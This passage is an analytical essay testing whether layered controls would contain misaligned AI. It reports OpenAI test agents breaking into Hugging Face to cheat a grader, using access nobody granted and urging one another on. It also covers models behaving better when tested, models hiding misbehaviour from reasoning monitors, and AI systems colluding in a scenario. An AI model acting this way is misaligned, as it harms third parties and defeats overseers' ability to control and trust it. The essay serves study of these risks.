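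The prediction covers only skill, but the danger also depends on how many people an AI can reach. A chatbot no more persuasive than a good fraudster could talk to millions of people at once. An agent trying to get a false supplier onto the hospital's approved list could approach every clerk with access to the list, and would need to persuade only one.

### Whether slow adoption gives people time

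People would have time to adapt to even a very capable AI if its use spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from diffusion, in which people take up a technology and organisations change to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades too, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions could then learn from early failures before much depended on the technology.

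The two camps interpret adoption figures differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They stress that having access to a tool, or trying it occasionally, is different from reorganising work around it.

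In July 2026 Narayanan still saw a huge gap between what people in various occupations could use AI for and what they do with it. One likely reason is that AI agents are unreliable. A firm can safely use an agent that succeeds 70% of the time if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but the agent is close to useless for unsupervised work if it fails unpredictably at any of them. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly the previous 24 months and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

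Alexander objects that averages don't matter much, because the boldest adopters set the pace. He is thinking mainly of governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies using their own models to build better ones. These companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so few of the usual obstacles slow them down.

Companies that adopt AI aggressively can be forced to reverse course. In August 2026 Ars Technica described a plan by Meta to become "AI-native" and cut some teams by 60%. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Meta had abandoned the plan, and described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms will not tolerate badly controlled AI for long. But Meta discovered the problem by running the agents, and a more capable system might do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

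The objection is strongest for AI companies. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into it. Slow adoption elsewhere gives little reason to expect a warning before something goes wrong inside an AI company.

### If AI improves itself

Recursive self-improvement would make the boldest adopters matter even more. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would gradually take over more of AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement began. Alexander agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that gradual change can still be very fast.

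Narayanan and Kapoor mainly answer that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however clever the drug's inventor is. This argument is good for cures but weaker for harm, because a system that breaks into computers needs neither a clinical trial nor anyone's permission. Alexander adds that a superintelligent AI could help its makers with some of the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy.

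Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has become more guarded. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities, and expressed doubts only in a footnote. In July 2026 Narayanan included an exception in the thesis itself, telling a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

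Narayanan is not very worried about recursive self-improvement. The term could mean a program that tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which would not be very new. It could also mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan thinks companies may soon achieve large gains in speed and efficiency with the first kind, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Creativity is hard even to test, and Narayanan thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries.

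Narayanan's team was then testing this by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people had already worked on but not yet published. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar study in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. The sample was very small, and companies have since released stronger models.

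AI's success in mathematics is a reason to doubt that a lack of creativity will hold it back for long. Seeing AI solve important open problems in mathematics helped change de Neufville's mind about forecasting. A computer can check a proof, so these successes fit Narayanan's distinction. But finding a proof can require the kind of surprising connection that Narayanan thought language models could not make. Much of AI research can also be checked, since researchers can measure whether a new training method works.

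Narayanan now describes the future as a race between people with AI and AI systems acting alone, and thinks people can make sure they win. In 2025 the first premise was mainly a claim about what human intelligence is. By July 2026 it had become partly a goal, which Narayanan says will take hard work, policy and politics. For example, Narayanan would not let AI systems own and run companies, even if they were aligned. The premise was supposed to make control easier, but on this account people stay ahead partly because they have already kept control.

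## Whether the controls would hold against a misaligned system

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that a misaligned system would run into too many obstacles to do catastrophic harm. It would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, hide its aims from people who were looking for them, and then get past defences built against human criminals.

### Earning trust in small tasks

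In the best-known story about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so, including those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nobody would give such power to a system that hadn't first handled smaller jobs well. For example, a robot that stole paperclips from a shop would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call this requirement "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

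The reasoning is sound for honest mistakes. If an agent completes 10,000 small tasks without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. But the calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones. It doesn't apply to a new kind of task, or to an agent that behaves differently once it has more power.

Organisations also skip the step of trying a system on small tasks first. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is only modest evidence about consequential uses, because much less depends on a social network's chatbot. But Narayanan and Kapoor's test works only if people withhold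 trust after a failure, and people hardly did so in this case.

Deceptive alignment is a more serious problem for the test. A robot that takes orders too literally fails early because it doesn't understand what people want, but a system that understood this and had other aims could do every small task well in order to be given bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models.

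A system may defeat the test without a long-term plan, just by behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests after researchers trained them on texts describing evaluation procedures. If models can tell tests from ordinary use, good results overstate the models' safety, and evaluators may not know by how much.

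### Deception as an engineering problem

People who expect superintelligence fear deceptive alignment because they think a superintelligent system could easily hide its aims until it was ready to act. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They think defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of a model, although they concede that the value of this depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find. They also think that better AI improves the detection of deception, and that a system that fools its developers still faces the defences outside the company.

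Deception differs from most engineering problems, though, because trying to fix it can make it harder to detect. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to read it. Großmann cites research showing that these monitors help catch hidden misbehaviour, but that training a model against one can lead it to conceal the misbehaviour rather than stop. Monitoring also becomes less reliable when agents can detect that they are being observed.

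Mathematical results also show that, for sufficiently complex systems, no general procedure can always determine whether an action will cause harm. Großmann notes that these results describe the worst case, so engineers may still be able to verify a narrow property of a restricted system, such as a spending limit. The results rule out both a general guarantee of alignment and a perfect monitor, and monitors are among the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Großmann's position is fairly close to theirs, since he argues that alignment should complement political and institutional measures.

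### Defences built for human attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misalignment lies downstream, where harm would occur. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees who have revealed too much about themselves, write each a persuasive email, and use the passwords they give away to enter the company's systems. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff to be careful.

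Engineers developed these defences over decades to stop human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help against misaligned AI as well. A filter that stops a fraudster's email would stop the same email from an AI acting on its own. This is an advantage because nobody would need to know the AI's intentions, which are hard to establish.

The phishing defences, however, work mainly against outsiders. An AI agent deployed by a company starts on the inside, with a password and permission to use some of the company's systems. Firms have controls against dishonest employees, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment, and Narayanan and Kapoor include financial controls among their layers of protection. Controls of this kind are a better model than email filters for containing a misaligned agent.

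Scott Alexander doubts that any ordinary security would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's reply, he borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some caution with email will protect you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Organisations that face such opponents use the methods of espionage as well as computer security. The CIA still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is, so Alexander concludes that an intelligence service has to care about alignment.

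Most organisations can worry less about loyalty because they know whom and what they can trust. Gmail users, for example, don't suspect the spam filter of working against them. Ordinary attackers also have far fewer resources than a state and can't overturn the legal order that protects their victims. Alexander thinks a hostile superintelligence would make all of these assumptions false. The assumption about trust is already doubtful for any company that uses AI agents to guard against other AI agents.

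The analogy partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because intelligence services don't rely on loyalty alone. They also apply the rule of least privilege, restricting what each officer can see in case vetting has failed. Alexander doesn't reject control. The AI Futures Project considers it valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in one version of the project's scenario. The project also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable.

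The two sides disagree mainly about how long control will suffice, which depends on whether AI can become more capable than people who use it. The second premise is therefore less of a fallback than it seems, because there would be less reason to believe it if the first turned out to be false.

They also disagree about how to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that the AI safety community treats rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes an endless list of possible dangers. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. People handle most risks this way, but the approach is less reassuring against an opponent that can look for whatever the defenders left off their list.

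### Whether the layers would fail together

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any one layer to be perfect. They rely on several together, but these help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose a company has three checks on its agents, each of which misses 10% of failures. If the checks fail independently, the share of failures that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one weakness defeats all three, that share can be as high as 10%.

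The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each check still misses 10% of failures in total. All the checks miss the same 2% of failures, and their other misses are independent.

| Relationship between the checks | Missed per 1,000 failures, three checks | Missed per 1,000 failures, four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.1 |
| Same 2% missed by all | About 21 | About 20 |
| Same 10% missed by all | 100 | 100 |

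Even the small shared weakness lets through about twenty times as many failures as independent checks would, and adding a fourth check hardly helps.

Using AI to supervise AI could create a weakness, because the supervising system might be misaligned too. The AI Futures Project warns that there is no defence if both the attacker's and the defender's AI are misaligned. In the worst ending of its scenario, the American and Chinese systems are supposed to defend their countries against each other but make a deal with each other instead. The group concedes that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned.

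Narayanan and Kapoor worry about shared weaknesses too. They object to many applications depending on a few models, because a flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their own proposal spreads the layers across different organisations. A bank's fraud checks and an AI company's monitors probably miss different things, so together they should catch more than two monitors at the same company would. But a capable adversary could deliberately look for the few actions that every check misses.

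### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most public test of the premise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were taking internal tests of their hacking ability in July, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. The models obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

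The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got them. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days and gained nothing.

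Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed this kind of failure in 2025, using the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They expected agents designed to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. OpenAI uses the same boat race to explain what went wrong in July, when its agents were both dangerous and ineffective, in that their scores didn't improve.

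OpenAI had not extended several layers of defence to these internal tests, and the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. OpenAI also found that putting a model in its usual ChatGPT set-up can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends heavily on what surrounds a model.

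People were slow to act on the warning signs. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face, the downstream organisation, failed to keep the agents out but spotted the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came three days later.

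The agents showed some alignment. Some refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others recognised the problem and carried on. Großmann quotes an agent from an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group. The agent had noted that the attack was outside its task, but then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Großmann argues that aligning each system separately doesn't guarantee a well-behaved group, which is a reason to control the group as well.

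The incident was one of several. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three recent cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, an agent running Anthropic's Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) during testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

These cases provide less evidence about deceptive alignment. The agents at OpenAI wrote down what they were doing in fairly plain language, so monitors could have caught them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many safety researchers expect future agents to learn to reason covertly, which would leave monitors without their best source of evidence.

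### Trouble before deployment

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that because risks arise at deployment, people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development". The break-in counts against that advice, since OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. The claim that risks arise at deployment could still hold if an agent with tools and a network connection counts as deployed, whatever its developer calls it. But then deployment begins inside the AI company, so the speed of capability development still matters.

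The incident also exposes a gap in the idea of earned trust. The agents took access to Hugging Face's internal systems without anyone having decided that they were reliable enough to have it. A policy of granting power slowly offers no protection against this unless other controls enforce it.

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". On this view, dangerous behaviour should become visible before it becomes disastrous. The rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to a conversation in Asterisk between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about whether AI progress has a speed limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar case by comparing the break-in with the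 Morris worm of 1988. The worm, a student's experiment, infected about 10% of the machines on the internet and prompted institutions to prepare for malicious attacks.

OpenAI did respond strongly. It quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

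This is the kind of learning from early failures that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. However, OpenAI halted the tests only after the break-in, and decided for itself what to pause and for how long. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies organise themselves, because known techniques don't help unless someone turns them on. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes two proposals in Congress with similar aims. One would require developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits, and the other would require them to be able to shut down their AI quickly.

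The continuity argument also has a selection problem. The evidence that rogue agents are bad at hiding comes from agents that somebody caught. Any that hid successfully would be missing from the record, so we can't tell from public incidents whether any exist.

### Calling the risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think it is more like the risk of the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth than the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of nuclear war depends on how an unpredictable future unfolds, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

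The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would also put the chance of nuclear war at zero or 100%, and newly discovered facts, such as China's plans for Taiwan, could change anyone's estimate. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. There is also no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. The AI Futures Project concedes that catastrophic AI risk is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree. This view seems right, and it makes the label a weak basis for treating the two risks differently.

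The AI Futures Project's second objection is that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. It gives the example of early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread, while the other pointed out that very bad scenarios seldom happen. People who waited for more certainty lost time they could have used to prepare. The project admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, but argues that being unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were.

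That objection is less damaging because Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend precautions. Besides resilience measures against misuse, they want governments to fund more research on AI risks and require companies to report AI failures. They see many of these as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They resist licensing and similar restrictions partly because these would rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In practice, they and their critics disagree about whether to accept burdensome restrictions before anyone knows if milder measures are enough.

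The comparison with the asteroid YR4 is only partly reassuring. Astronomers could keep measuring YR4 because the possible impact was seven years away and measuring it didn't bring the impact closer. Nobody knows when catastrophic misalignment might occur, and AI companies learn how their most capable systems behave by building and running them, which could itself bring the danger closer.
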